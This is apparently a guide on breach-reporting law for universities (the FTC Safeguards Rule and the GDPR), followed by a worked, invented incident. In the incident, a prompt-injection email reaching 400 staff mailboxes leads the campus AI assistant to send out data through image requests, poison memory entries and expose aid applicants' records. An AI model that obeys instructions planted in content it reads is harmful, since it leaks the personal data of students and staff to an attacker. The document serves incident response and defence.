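The Safeguards Rule comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It covers every college in the federal student aid programmes because it treats them as financial institutions, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates to “Safeguards Rule” Has Impacts for Higher Education Institutions* (2022). The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), the amendment that introduced the reporting duty, sets the reporting threshold at 500 consumers. The 30-day reporting deadline took effect in May 2024, according to the National Law Review's *FTC’s New Data Breach Notification Requirement*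 (2023).

EDUCAUSE's *FTC Publishes Final Breach Reporting Requirements Under the Safeguards Rule* (2023) explains that colleges report breaches through a form on the FTC's website. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the rule requires notice only to the FTC, which publishes it, and not to the people affected. The rule also presumes that anyone who accessed unencrypted data without authorisation acquired it, unless the institution has reliable evidence that they did not. A college without good logs may therefore have to report a leak that was actually small.

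The GDPR applies to universities in the EU and can apply to those elsewhere that offer courses to people there. Britain has its own version with the same 72-hour limit. A breach includes unauthorised changes to personal data as well as leaks, so an injection that alters a student's record could count. The university can send its notice in stages if it doesn't yet have all the facts. It must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

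The 72-hour limit may change. The European Commission has proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring notice only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until a new law takes effect, universities should plan for 72 hours.

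### A hostile email in 400 mailboxes

In this invented case, an American university takes part in federal student aid and has a small campus in Ireland. At 9.40 on a Tuesday morning, an alert shows that the AI assistant for staff requested an image from an outside site while summarising someone's mail. The security team searches by source and finds four similar requests, all after the assistant retrieved the same email. The email reached 400 staff mailboxes overnight, and the assistant has retrieved it for 12 people.

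The incident lead switches off the assistant's mail connector for everyone, because the assistant could retrieve the email for any of the other 388 people at any moment. Staff can still read their mail themselves. The university should have already given the lead authority to switch off the connector without waiting for a committee. If the product has no separate switch for mail, the lead switches off the whole assistant.

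The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying evidence before containing an incident, while Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. Here, the team can stop the harm without losing evidence, because turning off a connector doesn't destroy any. Before deleting anything, the team suspends automatic deletion of the relevant logs and conversations, exports the audit records, and saves the original email with its technical headers.

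The team should tell the supplier about the incident without waiting for the clean-up to finish. The supplier's servers can relay the image requests, as happened in EchoLeak, so it may hold the only record of where they went. The team sends the supplier the email, the session numbers and the times, and asks it to preserve its records. The supplier can also check whether the same email has reached other universities.

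**The team removes every copy of the email**, including those in shared mailboxes, deleted items and forwarded messages, and blocks new ones. It searches for distinctive passages as well as the sender and subject, in case the attacker sent several versions. It also looks for files that the assistant created in the 12 sessions, because in one of the ReLeak attacks, a link in a saved file sent out data after the conversation had ended.

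For each of the 12 people, the team copies the entries added to the assistant's memory since the email arrived, then deletes any that the user doesn't recognise. The team also checks entries from later, unrelated conversations, because the injection may have acted after a delay. The team must also close the affected conversations, since the email's text may still be in them. If nobody can tell which entries are genuine, the team clears the whole memory, and the user loses some preferences.

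**Find out what left.** By Wednesday the team has combined its own records with the supplier's.

| People | What the records show | What the university assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The assistant retrieved the email but made no outside request | No data left, but the answers may be false |
| 3 | An outside request, with its full address | The text in the address left |
| 2 | An outside request, with only its size | Any part of the model's input may have left, up to that size |

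One of the last two people is a financial aid officer, whose question also led the assistant to open an unencrypted spreadsheet of 640 aid applicants. The supplier's records show one request of 900 characters. If a name and an award take about 40 characters, the request could have held data on about 22 applicants. Without knowing the request's size, the university would have had to assume that data on all 640 had leaked.

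The university notifies the 12 staff on Tuesday, because they may need to recheck decisions based on the assistant's answers. It sends the other 388 a short message saying that it has removed the email and asking them to report any copy they forwarded.

The university can't tell which 22 applicants' data was in the request, so it writes to all 640. The letter explains what data may have been leaked and what the university doesn't know. It shouldn't say there is "no evidence of misuse" if the university has no way of seeing such evidence.

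The FTC counts the applicants whose data someone acquired, not the 12 staff. The size of the request suggests about 22 applicants, well below the threshold of 500. The university's lawyers have 30 days to decide whether this evidence is reliable enough to overcome the rule's presumption, though reporting anyway is the cautious choice.

The other person whose request was recorded only by its size was working on applications to the Irish campus. By 2 pm on Tuesday, the team was reasonably certain that applicants' personal data had leaked, so the GDPR notice is due by 2 pm on Friday. The university sends what it knows by then and adds the rest later.

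Before switching the tool back on, the team puts the saved email into test accounts that hold only invented data, repeats the original requests many times, and tries new wordings and other ways of sending data out. Microsoft also recommends close monitoring for a period after each fix.

If the tests go well, the team restores the connector to a small group first. But if the supplier has blocked only this email or this image route, a different email could still reach the same files, so the financial aid office should keep outside mail out of the assistant even after everyone else has the connector back.
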